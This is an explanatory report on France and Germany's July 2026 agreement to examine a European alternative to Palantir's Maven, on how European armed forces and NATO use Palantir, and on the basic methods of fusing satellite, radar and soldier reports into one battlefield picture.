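# Battlefield data fusion and the Franco-German search for a European alternative to Palantir

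## Why France and Germany want their own battlefield data software

Battlefield data software gathers reports from an army's satellites, radars, drones and soldiers and shows them to commanders on one map. NATO and several European armed forces get theirs from Palantir, an American company. In July 2026 France and Germany agreed to examine a European alternative. France already had a candidate, the command-and-control system Arcadia, and by September the two governments disagreed over it.

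### One truck, three reports

Suppose a truck is driving towards a bridge. A satellite photographs it at nine o'clock, and the image shows its position precisely but reaches headquarters an hour late. Just before ten, a radar detects something moving along the same road. The radar measures speed and direction well but can't tell a truck from a bus. Then a soldier on a hill radios that he can see a military truck, maybe two kilometres short of the bridge. An officer who plots every report now has three vehicles on the map instead of one.

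Data fusion combines reports from different sources about the same things into one estimate that is better than any single report. The hard part is deciding first whether the reports concern the same truck. A person or a program has to check whether a truck at the position the satellite recorded at nine could have reached the position the radar recorded at ten, and whether the soldier's rough distance fits. If so, the map can show one symbol, with the type of vehicle from the soldier and the speed from the radar. The map will leave out a truck if reports about two trucks are wrongly matched, and show extra trucks if reports about the same one are not matched.

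The common operational picture is the shared map of its own forces, other forces and events that a headquarters works from. Commanders use it to decide whether to send a drone for a closer look, warn a unit at a bridge, or do nothing because a truck on the map is their own. Command and control, or C2, is the military term for the people, procedures and software through which commanders direct forces.

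US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many sensors produce data in their own formats, and analysts used to work across several disconnected systems, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, said in March 2026 that people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. He was speaking from memory and has a stake in the story, but his complaint is plausible.

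Artificial intelligence helps staff handle more data than they could review themselves. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Computer vision software, which recognises objects in pictures, can mark what looks like a vehicle so that analysts check the marks and skip the empty desert. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let staff query the data in ordinary sentences. Other algorithms rank options, such as which aircraft could reach a place soonest. These tools provide targeting support when they help staff find, check, prioritise and track possible targets, but publicly stated policy leaves the decision to people.

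### How Palantir came to build Maven

Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's scattered data. TRT World's *French spy agency ends Palantir contract in push for digital sovereignty* reports that the billionaire Peter Thiel founded the company in 2003 and had backing from the CIA. The American military was using Palantir's software well before AI had much to do with it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the subject, describes how Cukor helped bring the platform to Afghanistan in 2011. It had 250 users within eight weeks, and its side-by-side display of records from different sources revealed that American forces had raided the same location at least 20 times.

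Project Maven began separately in April 2017, when the deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, set up a team under Cukor because analysts could not keep up with millions of hours of drone video. Its aims were modest by later standards. Cukor wanted algorithms that could pick out 38 classes of objects, and he hoped one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three, according to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon and would complement the human operator.

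Kraus writes that in the first field trial, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and that even after it began to help them occasionally, more than half of its detections were wrong. In 2018 Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested.

That same year Cukor turned to a different weakness. Units saw Maven's detections in whatever video viewer they had, and he wanted a single platform for all the detections. Several organisations, including Palantir, worked on prototypes, and Palantir's version largely won. It became the Maven Smart System, so "Maven" now means both a Pentagon programme with many strands and the Palantir-built platform that soldiers look at. European governments are arguing about the platform.

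The Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 267 of them on the busiest day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Exercises are less demanding than war, but by March 2026 the Pentagon was using Maven in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours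 of the war with Iran, CSIS writes. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and one companion system, which gives some idea of the scale of funding a European competitor faces.

### From NATO's purchase to the July declaration

NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after first outlining the requirement, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by its communications agency, NCIA. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) pointed out that NATO was committing itself to American software during disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the alliance's future. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of NATO's transformation command, later defended the choice. He argued that the Americans were already using the product,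 that buying it off the shelf was the quickest way to meet an urgent need, and that there was "no real competitor" that could deliver something similar fast enough. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says* summarised his remarks in May 2026.

A month after those remarks, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, would drop Palantir for a French firm, ChapsVision. France and Germany had meanwhile agreed to abandon the joint fighter aircraft at the centre of their Future Combat Air System (FCAS), but kept the software side, a "combat cloud" of data links between warplanes. On 10 June, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the two countries' defence ministers would work out a plan for the combat cloud before the governments met in July (The Star, *Germany's Merz says new Franco-German air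 defence data project to be outlined*, 2026).

That meeting took place on 17 July. Merz and President Emmanuel Macron first chaired the Franco-German Defence and Security Council at Nörvenich air base and then joined their cabinets in Brühl, according to *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW. The council's conclusions cover subjects from nuclear exercises to Lebanon and mention the software in a single sentence, item h) in a list of industrial projects. To foster data sovereignty, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) declared, "France and Germany will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone". They are to consider data-centric security (protecting each piece of data with its own label and access rules), artificial intelligence and cloud products from both countries,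 including "the French ARCADIA solution as well as comparable German solutions".

France and Germany have agreed only to examine the development of a digital backbone, a much weaker commitment than agreeing to develop one. They make stronger promises on other projects in the same document. For air combat, they "will define" a common standard. On JEWEL, a missile early-warning initiative, they "will continue the implementation". For their future tank, they will take research on networked combat as far as a proof of concept. The sentence on the digital backbone includes no deadline, budget, lead company or requirement to deliver a prototype. A regular dialogue between the two countries' top armament officials will cover it along with every other joint project.

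Some of the coverage made stronger claims than the text. TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* uses "build" in its headline but "examine" further down. Politico was more careful, judging by the Ukrainian summary in InternetUA's *Франція та Німеччина хочуть створити європейську альтернативу Palantir* (2026), where the two countries promise to consider the possibility of an alternative.

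News reports also link the July declaration to Palantir, but its text mentions neither Palantir nor Maven. The link comes from Arcadia, which French officials have been offering to allies as an alternative to Maven. The declaration's "digital backbone" is a loose term for shared military data, AI and cloud infrastructure, which could support either a European Maven or several national systems that exchange data. The two governments could therefore fully comply with the text and still end up with separate software.

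On 3 September Politico reported on internal German government notes. Officials in Berlin feared that Arcadia would create a new dependency, this time on French companies, according to TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. TNW had not seen the notes itself.

On 16 November, Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* that defence ministries across Europe, not just in France and Germany, were looking for ways to rely less on American technology. According to the fuller text in The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, France and Germany both hoped to field an alternative in 2027, and the Netherlands wanted a European product within two years. Some of the officials interviewed conceded that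 Europe had no exact equivalent of Palantir in scale or operational experience.

### Why now

The reason cited most often is that European governments are no longer confident that the United States under Donald Trump is committed to the continent's security. TNW calls this the one driver that the French, German, Ukrainian and British efforts share. Reuters reports that the Trump administration is scaling back the US military presence in Europe and pressing Europeans to look after their own defence. *Germany and France initiate nuclear cooperation as Europe seeks greater security independence* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Journal, places the Franco-German nuclear cooperation announced on 17 July in the same context.

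In July the French and German governments wrote of reducing "our strategic dependencies" without naming anyone, and presented the whole package as part of "a stronger Europe in a stronger NATO". Lecornu had said more bluntly in June that France could not rely on tools developed by foreign powers.

This worry is sharper with software than with artillery. A howitzer can keep firing after its owner falls out with its maker, at least until spare parts run out, but a data platform needs updates, licences and often the supplier's own engineers, who may then see the data. German officers particularly objected to giving outsiders that access. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, the head of the Bundeswehr's cyber command, was interested in what Palantir's software could do but called it "simply inconceivable" to let industry staff into the national database, Euronews (2026) reported. European officials also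 had an example of dependence in November, when Ukraine reported further serious disruptions along the entire front line to its access to SpaceX, the American company that dominates satellite communications.

Nobody can say how likely an American cut-off is. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) described the risks of dependence as "some real and some alarmist", which seems about right. Data sovereignty, the aim written into the July text, is a state's ability to decide who can see, process, move or withhold its data. A state might achieve much of this while still running some foreign software. Vandier takes roughly this view, and has argued that control over data is a more realistic short-term goal for Europe than full technological autonomy.

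The collapse of the joint fighter project gave France and Germany a motive more specific to the two of them. Merz spoke of a "sobering reality" and wanted to step up cooperation in other fields, according to the German Federal Government's *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026). Shared data was one field where the two countries could still cooperate without first agreeing on who would build the aircraft, though it is unclear whether they can agree on who will build the software.

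A European replacement for Maven would have to meet five requirements. It must combine data, which means working out many thousands of times a day whether, say, three reports describe the same truck. It must support decisions, because with only a better map, headquarters staff would still have to do all the searching and planning by hand. It must work with allies, and NATO's own headquarters already use Maven. It must stay under national control, since otherwise there is little point in leaving Palantir. It must also be ready in time. Vandier has told European governments and companies that they need to prove they can deliver working systems quickly, and they have to compete with the six months NATO took to buy Maven.

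## What European armed forces use Palantir for

NATO took six months to buy Maven and another 15 to clear it for full use, and even then it had not finished the rollout to its lower headquarters. Britain's armed forces use Palantir's software every day, the Dutch use a little of it, Poland has signed a letter, and the Bundeswehr has refused to buy any.

### NATO's headquarters

The buyer was Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that plans and runs its military operations. Its main headquarters, SHAPE, is in Mons, Belgium. SHAPE oversees three joint force commands, in Brunssum, the Netherlands; Naples, Italy; and Norfolk, Virginia. When NCIA announced the deal in April 2025, it expected Allied Command Operations to start using Maven within 30 days.

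SHAPE set up a small team, Task Force Maven, to bring in the software. Three of its members explained the fast purchase in *Making NATO More Agile and Lethal* (Wavell Room, 2025). They wrote that they had followed NATO's normal steps for requirement, approval and funding, but with much more urgency, and that buying such a system used to take up to two decades. They were describing their own success, so their account may be too favourable. They also wrote that team members had been working on the problem for a year, often as volunteers, so the official six months leaves out a good deal of preparation.

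NATO first used Maven in an exercise in May 2025. In August the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which directs its largest exercises, hosted Maven training for more than 100 people, with one course for general users and another for developers. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the task force, said the first real test would be the exercise Steadfast Duel later that year (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). Steadfast Duel was the first NATO exercise to train all three joint force commands at once.

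NRDC-ITA (2026) reported that the staff of a NATO corps headquarters in northern Italy finished their own Maven course in January 2026. The corps was leading the Allied Reaction Force, which NATO can deploy at short notice, and was about to take part in an exercise with some 10,000 people from 11 countries. During the course the staff also worked with SitaWare, a Danish command-and-control program, and with NATO's older planning and logistics tools, none of which Maven had replaced.

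The rollout went more slowly than some of NATO's statements suggest. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre described Maven as deployed across Allied Command Operations. Seven months later Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander in Norfolk, said that SHAPE and Brunssum had it and that his headquarters would start integrating it in April or May. He told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May*).

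Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to a SHAPE statement that the Joint Warfare Centre republished as *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NCIA confirmed that the software met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's security accreditation board separately approved it for the alliance's classified network, and David said this allowed NATO to use Maven for both exercises and real missions.

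Some reports omitted the word "technical", including Rozouvan (2026), *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Reuters went further, according to InternetUA's summary, and reported that NATO had announced Maven was ready for regular use throughout the alliance's structures. But SHAPE wrote that the milestone "paves the way for further implementation" in its subordinate headquarters. NATO has therefore declared that the product is finished and safe to use, but not that every headquarters uses it.

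David told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that Maven had more than 10,000 users (*NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*). He gave no figure for how many use it regularly. His own team had eight people and was due to double in size.

### What NATO staff do with Maven

NCIA listed the tasks as combining intelligence, targeting, tracking the battlespace, planning, and speeding up decisions. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia*, an Italian summary of reporting in The Times, says NATO uses Maven to watch Russian troop movements near its eastern flank. If soldiers from Russia's elite 76th Air Assault Division moved close to the Estonian border, the software should quickly flag it. Staff can also use it to look for weak points in NATO's defence plans and identify possible military targets.

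Maven depends on data from NATO's existing systems for all of this. David told a 2026 conference in Brussels that the task force had connected 15 of them in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, has named three: NATO's joint targeting system, its Intelligence Functional Services, and a tool called Joint Operations Center Watch. The connections are meant to let an officer checking a possible target see both the intelligence and the operations centre's information on it without opening three programs.

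NATO staff also build their own applications on top of Maven. David counted just under 50 at the time of the conference, and expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of 2026. Firms from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have connected their products too, and Maven can run language models from the French company Mistral as well as from Meta. NATO's innovation programme, DIANA, picked ten more prototypes from 425 entries. This helps European software companies, but it also makes Maven harder to replace, because a switch would mean moving or rebuilding every application built on it.

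David told the conference that his team had a larger aim, to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", the military term for the steps from detecting a target to attacking it. So far NATO has said more in public about exercises. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, the German officer who commands the Joint Warfare Centre, said that in the spring 2026 exercise Maven helped the organisers by automating the scripting of events in the fictional war and the responses of the opposing forces. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that Vandier leads, says that the training centres are still working out which exercise functions belong in Maven and which may need other tools.

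### Was there really no competitor?

Vandier defended the purchase by saying that no real competitor could have delivered something similar in time. That claim is hard to test because NATO never held a competition. The allies agreed to buy from Palantir alone, according to *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025). A SHAPE representative told Rozouvan that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO nations.

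He was still probably right, since some officials saw no European equal to Palantir even in November 2026. The Jerusalem Post reported that NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters he had yet to find anything else that could combine such varied data as flexibly. Vandier is a more convincing witness because he is a French admiral and France is building the rival, whereas Grynkewich is praising an American product that his own headquarters uses.

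His argument depends on the date, though. In 2024 NATO could take Maven or wait for something that didn't exist yet, but a government choosing in 2027 may have a working European system to compare with Maven. The six-month figure also understates how long Maven took. About 21 months passed between NATO outlining its requirement and the approval in June 2026, which seems a fairer standard for a European supplier.

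### Britain

Britain's armed forces have by far the largest published Palantir contract of the European forces considered here. The Ministry of Defence has worked with Palantir since at least 2015, according to *Revealed* (Colbert, 2026), an investigation for the news site The Nerve. In late 2022 the ministry signed a three-year, £75 million agreement to use Palantir's tools at every security classification (Ministry of Defence, *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement*, 2023).

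The ministry signed a follow-on agreement on 30 December 2025. It is worth £240.6 million and runs from April 2026 to March 2029, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026). That comes to about £80 million a year, up from £25 million. The money pays for licences and support for data analysis at all levels, from long-term strategy to live operations, and the software must work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. The ministry did not mention Maven in either notice, so it is unclear how much of the British software is the same product NATO bought.

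British forces use Palantir's tools. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told the House of Commons in February 2026 that the Ministry of Defence used them "on a daily basis" to support operations and wider data analysis (transcript in Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). He did not say which units use them or for which operations.

The Ministry of Defence awarded the new contract without a competition. Its reasons, set out in *UK5* (2025), a notice published two weeks before the signing, are the best public evidence of what replacing Palantir would involve. British military data analysis runs on an architecture that only Palantir can license and fully support. A new supplier would have to rebuild it and obtain security accreditation again, and the ministry would have to retrain its staff. The ministry also expected a switch to disrupt current operations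 and planning and make it harder to work with NATO and other allies.

The difficulties on the list are real, and they had built up by the end of a £75 million agreement. Still, a government that wants to avoid competition has every reason to make switching sound difficult. In the February debate the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley complained that Britain could no longer get out, and asked what the exit strategy was. Pollard replied that the ministry kept all its contracts under review and wanted more British companies to offer AI services, but he described no plan for leaving.

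Reports sometimes confuse these contracts with a partnership that Britain and Palantir announced on 18 September 2025. Under it, Palantir is to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and make London its European defence headquarters. The company is also to help the British armed forces develop tools for intelligence analysis, decision support and targeting, according to the British government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* (2025). Some of these tools would become part of the Digital Targeting Web, a planned British network to link sensors, commanders and weapons.

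Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, presented the £750 million in the announcement as money that would go into defence technology, but the government wrote only that the partners would identify opportunities that "could be worth" that much over five years. Pollard later called the announcement non-binding in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence: Palantir* (2026). The daily use he described to MPs is based on the contracts, whereas the partnership's targeting tools were still to be developed at the time of the announcement.

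Nobody outside government seems to know exactly how much the British armed forces have spent on Palantir. Colbert found £196 million of Ministry of Defence spending from April 2021 to 2026. In November the Financial Times reported £186 million over the past decade that the published contracts don't account for, according to *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026). The two sums cover different periods and may overlap, so they can't be added together.

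### The Netherlands, Ukraine and Poland

Derk Boswijk, the Dutch state secretary for defence, told parliament that the Dutch armed forces have used Palantir since 2010, but on a "very limited, compartmentalised, and small scale" (Anna Desmarais, *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor Palantir?*, Euronews). He promised members of parliament a full alternative within two years. By November he was meeting possible suppliers and expected to need a combination of Dutch and other European companies. He told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge about AI and decision-making, but that it is "very fragmented".

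The Netherlands should find it easier than Britain would to stop using Palantir, because it has less to replace. Leaving would not remove Maven from the country, however, because the NATO headquarters in the Dutch town of Brunssum was one of the first to get the software.

Ukraine is the only country on this list that has used Maven in a major war on its own territory. Reuters describes its use against Russia as wide, but gives no contract, price or list of units. The word "use" is also somewhat ambiguous, because public accounts often don't distinguish between Ukrainian staff working in Maven directly and Ukraine receiving targets from US forces that use it. The 18th Airborne Corps sent Ukraine targets in 2022, and the Ukrainians didn't need their own copy of Maven to benefit from them.

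The software's use in Ukraine has helped to sell it elsewhere. Pollard said one reason for Britain's 2022 agreement was the effect of such technology on operations in Ukraine, and the British government promoted the 2025 partnership by citing tools "already tested in Ukraine". Palantir is also using the software's wartime record to try to win over Germany.

Poland's defence ministry has only signed a letter of intent with Palantir, in October 2025. Such a letter records what the two sides would like to do together and is not an order for software, so it doesn't put Poland in the same group as Britain.

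The evidence for other armed forces is thinner. Startmag names Sweden among the countries that have decided to use Palantir's technology, without saying what Sweden bought. Desmarais lists a €16.5 million Spanish government contract from 2023 but doesn't identify which part of the government uses the software. She also reports that Denmark signed a seven-year deal that included Maven and is now looking for local solutions. The Danish claim is somewhat uncertain, because the country's best-known Palantir system, POL-INTEL, belongs to its police.

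### Germany's indirect use

Germany does not buy Maven, and the Bundeswehr has left Palantir off the shortlist for its own data platform. Germany still receives analysis that allies produce with Maven, which it could hardly avoid as a NATO member. If staff at SHAPE used Maven to notice Russian units moving towards Estonia, they would warn Berlin along with every other allied capital, and the German government would accept the warning even though it was produced with Maven.

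German officers also help run the headquarters that use Maven. General Markus Laubenthal was SHAPE's chief of staff when NATO bought it, and he welcomed the purchase in NCIA's announcement. Von Butler has been bringing it into NATO's exercises. France is in a similar position, and the letter confirming that Maven met all the requirements went to a French officer, Lieutenant General Ludovic Pinon de Quincy, SHAPE's vice chief of staff.

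This arrangement keeps outsiders out of the Bundeswehr's database but does less to reduce Germany's dependence on Palantir. If NATO lost access to Maven, Germany would lose whatever analysis NATO had been producing with it. A national German platform would not prevent that loss, and neither would Arcadia unless NATO's own headquarters adopted it or could quickly switch to it. Louis Mosley, a senior Palantir executive, told Reuters that he still hoped to persuade Germany to buy from the company directly.

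### Do nineteen European countries use Palantir?

On the public evidence, the armed forces of Britain, the Netherlands and Ukraine clearly use Palantir, and Sweden's probably do. Including Poland's letter and the uncertain Spanish and Danish contracts would bring the total to seven. Nineteen European countries are sometimes said to use Palantir, but that figure is much too high as a count of armed forces.

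Some of the confusion comes from police and intelligence use of Palantir. In Germany, police in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia use a limited version of Gotham, another Palantir product, to investigate serious threats such as terrorism, Desmarais writes. In France, the known user is the DGSI, an intelligence agency. The list of nine countries includes Germany and France because of these uses, not because their armies use Palantir.

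British spending figures also include non-military contracts. Colbert's total of £992 million for Palantir contracts since 2014 includes £7.8 million of police software and a health service deal that could cost up to £330 million.

SHAPE's figure for Maven in April 2025 was nine NATO nations, which its representative didn't name. The United States is presumably one of them, which would leave at most eight in Europe. Counting every European NATO member would give about 30, because they all have a share in the alliance's own Maven system. Nineteen may be right for public bodies of every kind, including hospitals, but it shouldn't be taken to mean nineteen armies.

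### Users, tasks and status

| User | What it uses Palantir for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's Allied Command Operations | Maven for situational awareness, planning, targeting support and exercises | Cleared for all uses since June 2026; rollout to lower headquarters not finished when SHAPE announced this |
| United Kingdom | Data analysis for planning and live operations | Daily use; contract to March 2029 |
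| Netherlands | Limited use; tasks not public | In use; European alternative wanted within two years |
| Ukraine | Maven in the war with Russia | Wide wartime use; terms not public |
| Poland | Nothing confirmed | Letter of intent only |
| Sweden | Tasks not public | Named as a user; no contract details |
| Spain | Military use unclear | Government contract from 2023 |
| Denmark | Maven, according to one report | Military use unconfirmed; seeking local solutions |
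| Germany | Receives analysis that allies produce with Maven | No purchase by the Bundeswehr |

NATO did not disclose what it paid for Maven when it announced the purchase, Breaking Defense reported. US figures give only a rough idea of the price. The US Army awarded Palantir a five-year Maven contract worth $480 million in 2024, and its ceiling later rose to almost $1.3 billion, according to AFCEA.

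The law requires British ministries to publish a contract within 90 days or state why they are withholding it. The Ministry of Defence did neither with its Palantir contract, and when Amin asked why, an official blamed an "admin error". The ministry promised a redacted copy "imminently", but it had not appeared when he published his article on 12 November 2026. The terms on support, prices and termination would be useful to any government considering whether to sign with Palantir or leave it.

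Public information also gives little indication of how well Maven works for its European users. NATO has given numbers of users, applications and connected systems, but these don't show how often Maven's warnings are right or how much time it saves a headquarters compared with its previous software. France and Germany would need to know both to judge whether a European system is good enough.

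## Combining satellite, radar, drone and soldier reports into one picture

To show a truck once on its map when three reports describe it, a headquarters needs software that collects the reports, converts them into a common format and aligns their times and positions. The software then has to work out whether the reports describe the same truck, combine them if they do, and show the result with its age, sources and likely error. The main methods are public and decades old, and there are published figures on how well they work in merchant shipping, which has much the same problem.

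### From three reports to one truck

The software first needs a connection to each source. A modern drone may provide a live feed, while an old database may only allow a copy every few hours. Somebody may have to type in what a soldier reports over the radio.

The reports also use different formats. The radar gives a distance and direction from its own antenna, the satellite image gives latitude and longitude, and the soldier gives a rough distance from a bridge. One source may use local time and another universal time. If the software is off by an hour when it converts between them, it will misplace a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour by up to 60 kilometres.

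Even when the clocks are correct, the reports describe different moments. The software has to estimate where the truck in the nine o'clock image would be at ten, and allow for a larger error because the truck may have stopped or turned off. In *NavEYE*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with ships. They sailed through busy waters off Zhoushan in eastern China with a radar, a camera and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the transponder system ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. They moved all the reports onto a shared timeline with one-second steps.

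The software can now compare the reports and decide which belong together. *Fuzzy Functional Dependencies as a Method of Choice* includes an example from the Gulf of Guinea that shows how far apart two reports of the same ship can place it. A long-range radar and a transponder gave positions about 1.6 kilometres apart within five seconds of each other. The ship was moving at about 9 metres per second and could have covered less than 50 metres in that time, so nearly all of the gap had to be measurement error. But the two courses differed by less than two degrees and the speeds by less than half a metre per second, and the program treated the reports as one ship. That decision would have been much riskier if a second ship had been nearby on the same course.

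Matching objects across images quickly becomes harder as the number of objects grows. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) gives a formula for the number of ways to link the same set of points across several images. For ten vehicles in three successive images, the formula gives about 13 trillion ways, only one of which is right. Programs therefore rule out impossible pairs first, then look for the set of matches that fits best overall.

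In the Zhoushan trial, 63 percent of the matches were right when the program compared only positions, and 83 percent when it also compared speed and course. It still missed about a fifth of the true pairs. Two older methods did much worse in ports and anchorages, where 51 and 32 percent of their matches were right. Trucks on a road are probably harder to match than ships in some ways, because they drive close together at the same speed and don't broadcast their names.

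### A ship's position from radar and transponder

Once the software has matched two reports, it can average them, giving more weight to the more accurate one. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Research on shipborne aided navigation system based on enhanced traffic environment perception*, set out the standard formula for a ship that both AIS and radar have located. Each position x gets a weight of one divided by its variance, σ², where σ is the typical size of the error:

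combined position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

combined variance = 1 ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Combining two reports gives an estimate with a smaller variance than either report alone, so adding even a poor report to a good one improves the estimate. This holds only if the reports' errors are independent, neither source consistently errs in one direction, and the software has accurate figures for the size of the errors.

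In the Zhoushan trial, Liu and colleagues put a GPS logger on a 62-metre ferry to record its true track. Radar alone was off by about 215 metres and the transponder by about 87. The paper doesn't give the unit for these errors, but metres fit the rest of its results. From these errors, the formula gives the transponder 86 percent of the weight and the radar 14 percent. If the transponder placed the ferry 1,000 metres from a lighthouse and the radar placed it 1,300 metres away along the same line, the combined estimate would be about 1,040 metres. Its expected error would be 81 metres, slightly less than the transponder's alone.

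In practice, when Liu and colleagues averaged the two sources with fixed weights, the error was 100 metres, which is worse than ignoring the radar. They attribute this sort of result to radar errors that grow with distance. Standards from the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, allow a ship's radar to be wrong by one degree in direction, which is about 17 metres at one kilometre but 175 metres at ten. A fixed weight for the radar is too low when a ship is close and too high when it is far away. When the weights changed with distance, the error fell to 70 metres.

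The method's designers tested it on one ferry, so the exact gain may not carry over to other ships, let alone to trucks. I still expect the basic lesson to hold.

 Software that misjudges its sources can make the picture worse by combining them.

The last step is to put the result on the map. Each symbol should show when the latest report came in, which sources were used and how far off the position may be, for instance with a circle around it. Otherwise, an officer can't tell a truck that a drone is watching now from one that a satellite photographed an hour ago.

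### The levels of data fusion

Engineers usually describe this work with a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a research group of the US Department of Defense. According to *DF-DM*, the group introduced the model in 1987, and revisions followed in 1999 and 2004. Castanedo lists five levels, numbered 0 to 4. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues, 2025) calls the model the de facto standard and includes a sixth level for the user. *A Hybrid Framework for Maritime Surveillance* adapts the model for civilian use, to detect illegal activity at sea, and the examples below come from the same kind of work.

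| Level | Name | Example from watching ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source preprocessing | Remove radar echoes that come from waves |
| 1 | Object refinement | Match a radar echo to a transponder and estimate the ship's position |
| 2 | Situation assessment | Notice that two ships have stopped side by side far from any port |
| 3 | Impact assessment | Estimate whether they could be transferring illegal cargo |
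| 4 | Process refinement | Request a new satellite image of the area |
| 5 | User refinement | Let a coastguard officer change what the display shows |

The software turns the three reports of the truck into one symbol on levels 0 and 1. Much of the image recognition happens on level 0. On level 2 the software begins to describe groups. In *Intelligence Artificielle pour les centres de commandements et contrôle*, a paper from the French defence company Thales, a program combines individual tank symbols into three platoons so that a commander has less to read.

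Mistakes at one level carry over into the levels above it. If the software assigns only a 60 percent probability that a radar echo belongs to a particular ship, it shouldn't assign a 90 percent probability that this ship has met another one. Castanedo lists the handling of such uncertainty among the model's limitations, so a supplier can follow all the levels and still produce conclusions that look far too certain.

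### Palantir's ontology

Software that draws on dozens of databases also needs a consistent way to describe their contents. Palantir uses what it calls an ontology, a shared model of objects and their relations. The company's public documentation describes it as a layer that connects an organisation's datasets and models to the real things they represent.

Suppose a coastguard wants to use it. An administrator defines types of object, such as ships, ports and owners. Each type has properties, such as a ship's name and length, and links between objects record which company owns a ship or which port the ship is due in. The administrator then connects the databases to the model. If one database gives a ship's length in feet and another in metres, both can fill the same property once somebody has written the conversion. The ontology also defines the changes users may make, called actions, such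 as marking a ship as inspected.

This saves work later. A programmer building an alert for overdue ships can ask for data on ships and ports without knowing which tables hold it. When the coastguard connects another database, the alert can often use the new data without a rewrite.

Each object in the ontology needs a unique identifier, but the ontology doesn't determine whether two records describe the same ship. If their identifiers differ, they will appear as two ships until a matching rule or a person joins them. People also have to agree on what the words mean. If one unit counts a vehicle as ready when it can drive and another only when its radio also works, a shared "ready" property will mix the two meanings.

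Shared data models are older than Palantir, and a European company could build one. Redoing the work that customers have put into connecting their databases and checking the conversions would take much longer. The British Ministry of Defence gave a similar reason for staying with Palantir. But Palantir's documentation covers its general platform and doesn't show how NATO has organised its own ontology or how much work went into it.

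### What goes wrong

The most common problem is that reports are out of date. *Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking* (2021) used real transponder data with gaps of several minutes or hours. A ship travelling at 9 metres per second covers more than five kilometres in ten minutes, so its last known position soon becomes useless for finding it.

A sensor can also be reliable in one situation and nearly useless in another. When Fan and colleagues tested their system on a patrol ship on the Yangtze, the GPS direction was off by only four to five degrees while the ship sailed straight. After it moored, the display could show it pointing almost the opposite way, because GPS calculates direction from movement and a moored ship hardly moves. Software that gave the GPS direction the same weight in both cases would misreport which way moored ships were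 pointing.

Duplicates are harder to spot because they look like confirmation. If the soldier's message about the truck reaches headquarters through both his battalion and an allied unit that overheard it, the averaging formula will count one observation as two. In the ferry example, a second copy of the transponder's position would cut the calculated expected error from 87 metres to 62, although it adds no information. Double counting can also happen when two headquarters exchange finished estimates and each treats its own information, returned by the other, as new evidence.

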